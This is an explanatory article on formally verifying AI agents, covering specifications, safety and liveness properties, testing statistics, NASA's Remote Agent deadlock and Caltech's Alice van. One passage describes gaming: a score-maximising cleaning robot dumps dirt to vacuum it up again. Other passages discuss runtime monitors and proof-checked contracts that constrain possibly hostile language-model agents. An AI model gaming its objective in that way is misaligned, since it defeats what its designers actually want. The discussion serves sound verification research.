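# AI agents that misbehave in unfamiliar environments, and what formal verification can do about it

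## Agents, environments and what a proof about them says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to establish that a program or machine meets a precise statement of what it must do. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have found many bugs and security holes with it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also applied it to agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include spacecraft controllers, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, driverless cars and, most recently, programs in which a language model decides which database command to run next. An agent can pass every test its makers devise and still fail in conditions they did not foresee. A proof can cover untested conditions, provided the mathematics describes them.

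### Agents and their environments

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. A robot may sense with cameras and act with wheels, while a software agent receives and outputs strings of data. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects it or is affected by it, including people and other machines. For a language-model agent, this means the user, the files and web pages it reads, and the outside programs it runs through tool calls, which are requests to execute a command or make a payment.

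Some environments are much easier to describe than others. Russell and Norvig classify them by whether (1) the sensors reveal everything relevant, (2) the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, (3) each episode leaves the next unaffected, (4) the environment stays the same while the agent deliberates, and (5) the possible observations and actions are distinct and limited in number. Taxi driving meets none of these conditions, while chess without a clock meets all but the third, because earlier moves affect later ones.

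A proof about an ordinary program needs a description of the machine that runs it. That machine is fixed and documented, so one formal description of it serves for every program it runs. The designer of an AI agent, however, knows the agent's environment only in part. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, call this perhaps the most salient difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI.

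When an environment is unknown, the usual approach is to model it as able to do anything within broad limits. The proof then covers more than can really happen, which does no harm when verifying a device driver. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. Its designers may be unable to list all the variables that matter. And if the model lets other cars do anything at all, they may swerve into this one, so the analysis reports many crashes that no design could have avoided, and the real faults are hard to find among them. The designers can limit what other drivers do in the model, but then the proof depends on real drivers staying within those limits.

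### The theorem and its two weak points

Verification starts from three things: a model of the agent, a model of its environment, and a specification. A model here is a simplified mathematical description, and a specification is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. A theorem about an agent, as Russell and colleagues put it, has this general form:

> If the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirement ψ.

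A cleaning robot shows how much such a theorem can cover. An exercise in Russell and Norvig's chapter divides a floor into squares, some of them dirty. A light sensor under the robot detects dirt, and the action "suck" always removes it. Suppose the robot sweeps the floor row by row and, wherever the sensor detects dirt, sucks until the signal stops. Let φ be the assumption that suction always works, no new dirt arrives and no furniture blocks the sweep. Let ψ be the claim that every square is eventually clean. Each suck on a dirty square lowers the number of dirty squares by one, and the sweep reaches every square, so the number must fall to zero. The proof covers every room size and every arrangement of dirt, which are more cases than anyone could test.

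In a house with dried paint on one tile, the robot's sensor detects dirt, the suction does not remove it, and the robot stays on that tile until its battery runs out. The theorem is still true, because it is an implication that applies only to houses where φ is true, and φ is false in this one.

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and radar signals were bouncing off it. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof would probably not have exposed the problem. It would have checked the program against the designers' model of the sky, which left out the moon's reflection.

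A proof can also rest on a false assumption that nobody wrote down. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small software library that reads data from a stream. A computer-checked proof establishes that a test program which opens the stream, reads once and closes it never crashes, on any input up to 64 megabytes. Other programs may legitimately read twice. If the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 and then another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end of the data, because the code compares the request with the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left. The library's environment is the program that calls it, and the unstated assumption φ was that this program reads only once.

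The other weak point is ψ. The exercise gives the cleaning robot 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up and deducts one point for each action. If the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, it loses two points and gains 100 each time it dumps a piece of dirt and vacuums it up again, so a robot that maximises its score will do this forever. Russell and colleagues use this robot as their example of a mistaken requirement. Its behaviour satisfies the specification and no assumption about the house has failed, but the floor is still dirty. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is, although Russell and Norvig note that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

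Smith gives a numerical example. A specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C. When C is 14, a program with a valid proof of correctness returns 1 and 14. If the programmer then adds that neither number may be 1, a new program could return −1 and −14.

The two weak points can also combine. As long as no dirt gets back onto the floor, the dirt collected equals the dirt at the start minus the dirt that remains, so the robot that collects the most leaves the cleanest floor. "Dirt collected" is then a good requirement. It stops being one if the robot can knock over a plant pot and so put more dirt on the floor to collect. Russell and colleagues allow for such cases, in which satisfying ψ does harm only because φ is false, and the designer can repair either one.

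In engineering, verification checks a system's behaviour against its specification, while validation checks that the specification matches what people want and that the model matches the world. Russell and colleagues, who call the second "validity", contrast the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to prove it against. Smith would go further and drop the word "correct". A proof establishes that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with each other, which Smith calls "relative consistency".

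The complaint about the word is fair, but it is weaker as an argument against the practice. Smith concedes that attempting a proof forces designers to spell out their model and often exposes bugs. Once the model's assumptions are written down, other people can challenge them.

Both weak points persist in the newest work. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) prove a guarantee that holds for every agent, even a hostile one, because a separate program requires a proof before it carries out each of the agent's tool calls. The guarantee now rests on assumptions about the proof checker, the software that isolates the agent, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world, rather than about the agent itself, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues also accept that enforcing an agreement cannot fix mistakes in its terms.

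### Safety and liveness

Requirements on agents are mostly about time, so specifications often use temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Two of its symbols, □ (read "always") and ◇ (read "eventually"), are useful for expressing many of these requirements.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For a driverless car, one might be

□ (moving → distance ≥ d)

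or in words: always, if the car is moving, its distance from the nearest object is at least d. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as

◇ (at destination)

which reads: eventually the car is at its destination.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined the distinction formally. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it begins with a finite sequence of states after which the property can no longer be satisfied. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the doors stay shut until the car arrives" combines the safety property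 "the doors do not open before the car arrives" with the liveness property "the car arrives".

Safety and liveness call for different proofs. Safety proofs usually use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. Liveness proofs use a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, like the number of dirty squares in the earlier example.

A system can satisfy a specification made only of safety properties by doing nothing. For example, a car that never leaves the garage keeps its distance from other cars. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of programs that must never use a shared resource at the same moment, a requirement that is met if no program ever uses it. Liveness properties require that something eventually happens, and a common objection to them is that "eventually" could mean in a billion years. Lamport answers that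 a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since an observer with a clock can tell when the time has run out, but that modelling time is more trouble than it is worth in most applications. The untimed version is still informative, because a system that never finishes will also miss any deadline.

The distinction also limits what observation can show. A finite record of an agent's behaviour can prove that it broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property, because the required event might still have happened after the record ended.

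### What testing can establish

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and it has just completed n runs without a failure. How large could p still be? The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the largest p at which that chance is still 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If customers then run the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day.

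For rare and serious failures, the amount of testing required becomes unmanageable. RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether test driving could establish the safety of driverless cars. Human drivers kill many people, but they drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year in the United States, so the rate per mile is low. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND study, says a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure again follows from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the death rate per mile, 0.0000000109.

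Testing usually turns up some failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system that fails occasionally during testing but is good enough, because its true failure rate is about half the permitted rate p₀. If n tests give an observed failure rate r, the approximate 95 per cent interval is r ± 1.96 √(r/n). When r = p₀/2, the top of that interval falls to p₀ only once n reaches about 7.7/p₀. For a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, about 77,000 randomly chosen tests are needed, compared with 30,000 if there are no failures.

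All these figures assume independent events with a constant probability, which the rule of three requires, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. The tests must therefore include the same situations in the same proportions as deployment, and the agent must not change in between. The bound no longer applies if the agent moves to a new city, its software is updated, or an attacker searches for an input that makes it fail. A contributor to a mailing list on system safety, in a post headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful, because it shows the best case and some claims of safety fail even then.

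The same post raises a good objection to the RAND calculation. Nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage, and test miles add to the confidence people already have in its design. A proof can provide some of that earlier confidence. Smith would instead make experience in real use the main reason for trust, with proof as "added insurance". But where a single failure is intolerable, experience comes too late, and Smith does not accept simulation as a substitute because a simulator is built from the same kind of model as the program.

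### Four ways to use a specification

Model checking is an automatic search of every reachable state of a model for a violation of the specification. If the search finds one, it returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of events that leads to the failure, which an engineer can replay. The difficulty is the number of states, since thirty on/off switches already give over a billion combinations. Some model checkers work on the agent's actual program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one for robots whose decision-making program is written in terms of beliefs and goals. It can check, for instance, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Because this property concerns the agent's belief rather than its position, a robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy it in the wrong place. The designers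 gain a proof about the robot's decisions without having to model the terrain.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a written argument, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. It can cover infinitely many states, as the argument about the cleaning robot covered rooms of every size. It has also taken a lot of work. Lim and colleagues report that the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Language models now write such proofs, and the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expresses a similar hope that AI coding agents will make it feasible to prove many infrastructure components secure, but acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk.

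Synthesis computes a controller directly from the specification, typically by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. The result is correct by construction and needs no separate proof, but synthesis is just as vulnerable to a false φ or a mistaken ψ. If anything, a mistaken ψ is more dangerous, because there is no programmer whose common sense might make up for the error in the requirement.

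A runtime monitor is a program that checks an agent's actions against the specification while the agent runs, and may block them, without changing the agent itself. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends monitoring where a proof in advance, covering every way the agent might choose its actions, is intractable. No general procedure for producing such proofs can exist for arbitrary agents. A monitor can miss violations, since it may rely on fallible detectors, such as one that looks for personal information in a message. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on the probability of a violation without assuming that the detectors' errors are independent. If two detectors each miss one leak in a hundred, the chance that both miss the same leak is one in ten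 thousand if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in a hundred if they are not.

### Five challenges for verified AI

Seshia and colleagues use the name "verified AI" for the goal of building AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements. They list five challenges to achieving it.

- Environment modelling. Designers need guarantees that hold despite great uncertainty about the surroundings, including the people in them. Seshia and colleagues suggest deriving from the agent's own design the assumptions it depends on, in a form that the agent can check while it runs.
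- Specification. Nobody can write down in logic what it is for a camera image to contain a pedestrian. It is much easier to specify the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, and to leave the recognition component without a full specification of its own.
- Modelling learned components. A neural network has a vast number of parameters and no readable structure, and it may go on changing as new data arrives. Verification needs simpler stand-ins for it that are still faithful enough to prove things about.
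- Scalable engines. Present tools mostly answer yes or no about systems of moderate size. Learning systems also call for answers in degrees and probabilities, and for automatic generation of realistic test and training data.
- Design for correctness. Ideally designers would build the guarantee in from the start, but no established theory explains how to combine learned and conventional parts so that guarantees about the parts add up to one about the whole. It is also unclear how much they can settle at the drawing board and how much they must leave to checks during operation.

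## NASA's Remote Agent and the deadlock in deep space, 1997 to 1999

Remote Agent was an AI program that controlled a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1, for about a day and a half in May 1999. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed Remote Agent. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, calls the experiment the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. Less than 24 hours after Remote Agent took control, one of its three main programs stopped. Two years earlier, a group at Ames had used model checking to find the same kind of error in another part of that program.

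### A spacecraft that takes goals

Engineers usually operate a spacecraft by sending it long lists of commands, each with a time attached. Remote Agent took goals instead. Its two goals for the flight experiment were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that three programs turned such goals into action.

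- The planner chose and scheduled activities that would meet the goals. To work out its position the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids, and to photograph an asteroid it first had to turn. One plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.
- The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity down into commands and ran many tasks at the same time.
- Livingstone, the fault-diagnosis program, predicted from a model of the spacecraft what the sensors should read after each command. If the readings differed, it inferred the likeliest failure and recommended a repair.

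When no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. Nobody on the ground had written or checked the resulting commands in advance, and mission operators found onboard planning the hardest part to accept. They could still switch Remote Agent off with a single command. Doug Bernard, who managed the project at JPL, told the trade journalist McHale that Remote Agent could not learn, so at least the code that flew was the code the team had tested.

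### What the tests covered

The most realistic testbeds contained spare flight hardware and ran no faster than real time. The team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, so it did most of its testing on simulators, the fastest of which ran 35 times faster than real time. The team started from the scenario it expected to fly and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the spacecraft's responses.

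This work exposed many errors, although the published counts differ. Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 bugs found and fixed in 18 months. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports over 800 in six months. The project's log held 580 problem reports from two years, some of them requests for changes. The team also ran more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight testbed, but none of these tests triggered the error that later stopped the executive.

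Some tests of the planner wrongly assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when real turns could take over an hour. The test generator also covered every pair of parameter values but not every combination of three, so it could miss a failure that depended jointly on how long the engine took to start, how soon the next chance to photograph an asteroid came, and how long the turn lasted.

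Late in the project, the team found a better way to test whether the planner could cope if it had to replan at an arbitrary moment. There were 172,800 possible moments, one for each second of a two-day scenario. Engineers who knew the planner's model picked out the 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around them. These revealed two more bugs. The executive also had a weakness that depended on timing, but it lay in a gap between two consecutive instructions, and nobody had thought to test that gap.

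### The 1997 study with SPIN

The executive ran its tasks as threads, which are sequences of instructions that share a computer. A scheduler decides which thread runs next and can switch threads partway through a job. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. A test run follows one of these orders, and the tester does not choose which.

In April and May 1997 the Ames group checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for systems whose parts run at the same time. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) reports that SPIN had already found design errors in applications such as the code that controls telephone exchanges. SPIN is explicit-state, meaning that it stores each state individually. A state is every thread's position in its code and the value of every variable. From the starting state, SPIN tries each step that any thread could take next, stores the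 resulting states and continues from them, turning back when it reaches a state it has seen before.

This takes far less work than running every interleaving, because many interleavings pass through the same states. The two ten-step threads have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, although different variable values can multiply the number of states. SPIN saves more work through partial-order reduction, which skips reorderings that cannot affect the result, such as swapping two threads' updates to their own private variables.

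The model still had to be small enough to search. By hand, the group reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP, the executive's programming language, to 500 lines in SPIN's modelling language. They kept the operations on a lock table and left out most other details. The lock table prevented tasks from working against each other. For example, a task that needed the camera on would lock that condition, and no other task could then turn the camera off. A locked condition could still fail because of a fault on board, so a background task called the daemon watched for such failures.

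The group checked two requirements on this model:

1. A task releases all its locks before it ends.
2. Whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it eventually stop. In temporal logic, this is □ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed).

The first is a safety property, and the group checked it with an assertion at the end of each task. The second is a liveness property, so only an endless execution can violate it. SPIN can still find a violation, because an endless execution of a finite-state model must eventually revisit a state. SPIN converts the negation of the formula into a small automaton that accepts exactly the executions that break the requirement. It then runs the automaton in step with the model and searches for a loop that the automaton accepts. If no such loop exists, the requirement holds for every execution of the model.

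The searches typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took half a second to 20 seconds. They uncovered five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made the program do some work twice. The first requirement could be violated if the daemon interrupted a task just as it was about to release a lock, because the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against interruption, but not the release itself.

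Remote Agent's programmers said the study had found a major design flaw, as well as errors they would probably have missed otherwise. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week.

### The missed event

One of the errors that violated the second requirement was in the daemon. It slept until something changed, checked the lock table and went back to sleep. Changes could also happen during a check, so the executive counted them, and the daemon compared the current count with the one it remembered before it went to sleep. SPIN's counterexample went as follows:

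1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds everything in order.
2. It compares the two counts. They are equal, so it decides to sleep.
3. The scheduler switches away from the daemon, and a locked condition fails. The count goes up by one and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon runs again and goes to sleep, as it had already decided to do.

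The tasks that depend on the failed condition now continue despite the failure. The daemon misses the failure because it happens after the comparison that would have detected it, but before the daemon is asleep and can be woken by the signal. The Ames group suggested putting the comparison and the call to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler is not allowed to switch threads.

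The daemon could recover from this mistake because the next change of any kind would wake it. The code that failed in flight had the same gap, but in a thread that only one other thread could wake, and that other thread was waiting for the first. In outline, thread A waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, while thread B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. Suppose the count of event 1 is 7, and A has stored 7.

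| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Count of event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 7 with 7 and decides to sleep | | 7 |
| 2 | | Signals event 1, but A is still awake | 8 |
| 3 | | Goes to sleep until event 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep until event 1 | | 8 |

Thread A will not signal event 2 until event 1 wakes it, and thread B will not signal event 1 until event 2 arrives. Each thread waits for the other indefinitely, which is called deadlock.

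### The flight

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. The team first noticed that the planner was searching for a plan differently than it had in the rehearsal on the ground. This was because the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets, and the planner still found a correct plan. Remote Agent then faced a simulated fault in which the camera appeared to be stuck on, and it made a new plan that left the camera on.

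At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive was stuck, but the rest of the software was running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The engineers gathered what data they could and stopped the experiment, which had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. By late afternoon they had traced the problem to a missing critical section.

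They wrote a patch and tested it overnight with a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 approved the scenario but declined to send the patch, because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. Remote Agent therefore ran again on Friday, 21 May, with a known error in its code, and met the remaining objectives.

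This was a reasonable decision, but it shows a weakness of relying on tests, which take time to repeat after every code change. For the same reason, a board of senior team members had already rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes in the months before the flight. A model checker could have searched a model of the patched code in seconds, although the managers would have needed a reason to trust the model.

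Friday's run had a different problem. A message about the engine's state was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so the agent's record of the engine no longer matched the engine, though this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues write that the team had known about this vulnerability and could have removed it by repeating the messages at intervals, but had left that out of the experiment's scope. A proof that the executive never deadlocks would not have ruled out the mismatch, and any proof that assumed every message arrives would not have applied.

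### The weekend experiment

After Tuesday's failure, the Ames verification group offered to help. On Friday the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error. The group decided to finish by Monday, before the people who knew the answer returned, and called the work a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with those people. They did know that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process.

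The group split into two teams. The first read the code (10,000 lines, according to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*) and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday it gave these to the second team and explained the data structures, but not what it suspected. By Sunday morning, the second team had written a small model of the code in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after the 1997 study, translated this model into SPIN's language, and SPIN found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

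The group had built Java PathFinder because translating programs by hand had taken so long in 1997. They still had to translate by hand here because the executive was written in LISP, but Java has built-in threads and was more convenient for writing the model. Simplifying the code took about two hours because there was so little of it.

### How much the case proves

Testing had given little assurance against an error like this one. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team ran the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing the deadlock. By the rule of three, that still allows a failure rate of up to about one in 1,000 runs. This bound assumes that the ground runs resembled the flight, but thread timing may have differed. Havelund and colleagues point out that the schedule depends on the operating system and the other tasks running, so an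 interleaving that never occurs on one computer may occur readily on another.

Both parts of the theorem, the requirement and the assumptions about the environment, were unusually easy to state for Remote Agent. The requirement that threads should not deadlock needs no knowledge of the mission, and the scheduler in the SPIN model could simply be allowed to switch threads at any point. A traffic model that let other drivers do anything would include crashes that no car could avoid, but a program can be written to work under every schedule, and this one should have been. Remote Agent is therefore strong evidence that model checking can find timing errors between threads, but much weaker evidence that it can check an agent's decisions about a poorly understood world.

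The error pattern that SPIN found in 1997 stopped the executive on its first day in space. Engineers might also suspect that a model checker mostly finds errors too improbable to matter, but that was not true of this type.

The programmers wrote the failing code after the 1997 study had ended, so the study could not have caught the error directly, and nobody checked the code later. Havelund and colleagues explain that they had set out to evaluate the technology and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. A simpler measure might also have prevented the deadlock. Once the study had exposed the gap in the daemon, the programmers could have required every such comparison and call to sleep to share a critical section, and searched new code for exceptions.

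The 500-line model was also never proved faithful to the LISP program. Every error in the model was also an error in the program, but the program may have contained errors that the model left out. The programmers could trust the counterexamples because they could confirm them in the code, but if SPIN had found no errors, that would have been much weaker evidence about the program.

The weekend model limited the number of states by having its event counter run 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. This simplification changed the program's behaviour, because a thread that missed exactly three events would act as if there had been none. The group later automated the simplification step with a method called predicate abstraction. The tool replaces the counters with a record of whether certain conditions are true, such as whether A's remembered count equals the current count. If that condition is true and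 the current count rises by one, it becomes false. Where the tool cannot work out the new value, the model checker tries both. Lowry notes that abstractions of this type preserve the program's real errors but can introduce false ones, which someone must then examine and dismiss.

The weekend experiment is also less impressive than it first appears, because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. The teams suspected the fault from reading the code and used the model checker to confirm it. The Remote Agent team, working from the spacecraft's data, had already found the cause on the day of the failure without a model checker. Havelund and colleagues conclude only that model checking is useful for answering focused questions.

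Bernard and colleagues had mainly tested Remote Agent's descriptions of the spacecraft, and had only incidentally tested the general-purpose programs that used those descriptions. They recommend formal methods for these programs, especially multithreaded ones like the executive. The programs stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions could share the cost.

### Model checking for spacecraft since then

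The Ames group later rebuilt Java PathFinder to check Java programs directly, without translating them for SPIN. Lowry reports that one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. In another blind challenge, the aerospace company Honeywell asked the group to look for an error that testing had missed in an aircraft operating system. The group found it, and Honeywell set up its own model-checking team.

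The number of states remains the main obstacle. *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast that number grows in a model of a satellite's operating modes. With nine components and no messages between them, the model had 3,273 states. With 254 components it had 5.9 × 10⁷⁸, so each added component roughly doubled the total.

SPIN could handle 27 components within 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory. Symbolic model checkers, which represent whole sets of states in one compact diagram instead of storing each state separately, could handle all 254 within the same limits. They lost most of this advantage when the components sent each other messages that could wait in a queue. The best tool for finding deadlocks then handled 37 components with the shortest queues and 26 with the longest. Chrszon and colleagues consider this enough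 for most early designs, which rarely have close to 250 components. They also found several unintended deadlocks in their own satellite model while building it.

Engineers have since used model checking on critical parts of the software for the Mars Science Laboratory, which took the Curiosity rover to Mars, and on satellites and a launch vehicle. According to Chrszon and colleagues, however, only a few published projects report checking the design during development rather than afterwards, and specialists in formal verification did the work.

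NASA has also used verified runtime monitors, which don't require searching all of the system's states. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warn of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A computer-generated proof shows that each monitor's code matches its specification. The engineers still relied on randomised tests for evidence that the monitors would not crash.

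## Caltech's driverless van at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

In 2007, a driverless van called Alice failed because of the way its software interacted with its steering, whereas Remote Agent's deadlock eight years earlier lay entirely within its software. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had entered Alice in the Urban Challenge, a competition for vehicles that drive themselves in traffic. The organiser, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to a qualifying event.

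At the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, Caltech's driverless van, Alice, stuttered in the middle of an intersection and almost caused a collision. This fault had not appeared in more than 300 miles of autonomous test driving. In *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Burdick, duToit and colleagues attribute Alice's failure to qualify to poor performance in the merging tests. Members of the team later traced the cause of the stuttering and proved under what conditions the van would stay close to its planned path.

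### The van and its layers of control

Alice was a Ford van with cameras, laser scanners, radars and 25 processors. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) recall that 50 students and researchers spent 15 months programming and testing it. Its software consisted of dozens of programs running at once, in layers that Wongpiromsarn (2010) describes in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*.

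- The mission planner chose a route through a list of checkpoints, which the team received about five minutes before each run.
- The traffic planner applied the traffic rules and decided, for example, whether the van should stay in its lane, stop or overtake.
- The path planner produced a path that fitted those decisions and avoided obstacles.
- The controller computed the acceleration and steering angle needed to follow the path. An emergency braking function could override it if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from the path, and the path planner then computed a new path.
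- The driving software passed commands to the brakes, throttle, gears and steering. To protect the steering system, it limited how fast the wheels could turn to a new angle when the van was moving slowly.

The team separated sensing, planning and control so that it could develop the system quickly, according to *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment* (Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, 2008). It tested each component separately, relying on what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the other components and the surroundings.

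### The stutter

In the merging test, Alice had to stop at a T-junction, turn left into a stream of 10 to 12 cars with human drivers, and then keep circling for 30 minutes. It had two attempts, and Wongpiromsarn reports that it behaved unsafely in both. The failure was a loop:

1. The van is moving slowly, and the path planner gives it a path with a sharp left turn.
2. Because of the limit on steering at low speed, the van cannot turn sharply enough and runs wide of the path.
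3. The emergency braking function detects the deviation and slows the van down.
4. The path planner computes a new path from the van's current position. Since the van has run wide, the new path turns even more sharply.
5. The van is now moving slowly again, and the steering limit again keeps it from following the path.

Every component did what its designers intended. But the path planner worked only if the controller could follow whatever path it produced, and the braking function worked only if slowing down made the van safer. Neither assumption held for a sharp turn at low speed.

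By the rule of three, 300 miles without the fault are still consistent with a rate of up to one occurrence per 100 miles. The rate may have been higher on the merging course, which required repeated left turns. The team had also run thousands of hours of simulation without seeing the fault.

Alice had a milder problem of the same kind on another course, which had no traffic. The traffic planner correctly reduced the distance the van had to keep from obstacles so that it could pass through a narrow alley. But when the planner switched to its intersection mode, it reset this distance to the normal value, and the path planner could no longer find a way through. This happened three times, and the van spent nine minutes in the starting area. For the second attempt, the team made the smallest distance the default, and Alice finished the course in just over 23 minutes. Du Toit and colleagues note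 that shortcomings they saw in the traffic logic often came from other parts of the system.

### Modelling software and motion together

SPIN could search every state of the Remote Agent model because the model had finitely many. A van has infinitely many states, since its position, heading and speed vary continuously, but its software changes in jumps, such as when a new path arrives or the brakes come on. A hybrid system is a mathematical model that includes both kinds of change. Its executions alternate between continuous motion, described by differential equations, and instantaneous transitions. Researchers use hybrid systems to model many machines, including aircraft on converging courses.

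In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues model the motion of the van, Alice, with four equations. The van has position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, and its front and rear axles are a distance L apart. The controller sets the steering angle φ and the acceleration a.

- rate of change of x = v cos θ
- rate of change of y = v sin θ
- rate of change of θ = (v / L) tan φ
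- rate of change of v = a

The first two equations mean that the van moves in the direction it points. The third means that it turns faster when it drives faster or steers more sharply. Dividing the van's speed by its turning rate gives the radius of the turn, L / tan φ.

For simplicity, the model limits the steering angle itself instead of how quickly the angle can change. The angle can be at most δv, where δ is a constant, so a slower van must steer less sharply. With L = 3.5 metres and δ = 0.1, both among the values that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues plot, the angle can reach 0.5 radians at 5 metres per second, and the tightest turn has a radius of about 6 metres. At 1 metre per second, the limit is 0.1 radians and the radius is 35 metres. Braking therefore makes the van's tightest turn much wider, which is why the emergency braking made matters worse.

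A state is reachable if some execution of the model leads to it, and the van is safe if no reachable state is unsafe. For most hybrid systems with more than a few continuous variables, computing the exact set of reachable states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Algorithms exist for some restricted classes, but Wongpiromsarn objects that the restrictions are artificial. One class requires the continuous variables to be reset whenever the system changes mode, but a van's position does not reset when it brakes.

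### Invariants for continuous motion

A proof can avoid computing the reachable states exactly by finding a larger set that contains all of them and no unsafe states. The inductive invariants used in safety proofs are sets of this kind, but here they must hold during continuous motion as well as after each transition.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give a small example in which a controller has to keep a quantity s close to 1. The controller checks s every 0.1 seconds. If s is above 1, the controller makes it fall at a rate of 1 per second until the next check, and otherwise it makes s rise at the same rate. Suppose s starts between 0.9 and 1.1. A fall begins above 1 and lasts 0.1 seconds, so it ends above 0.9. A rise begins at 1 or below, so it ends at 1.1 or below. The interval from 0.9 to 1.1 is therefore an invariant, which means that s never leaves it, wherever in the interval it starts.

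In more complicated systems, checking the boundary of the set is enough. If the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary, the system cannot leave the set. This check uses the differential equations without solving them.

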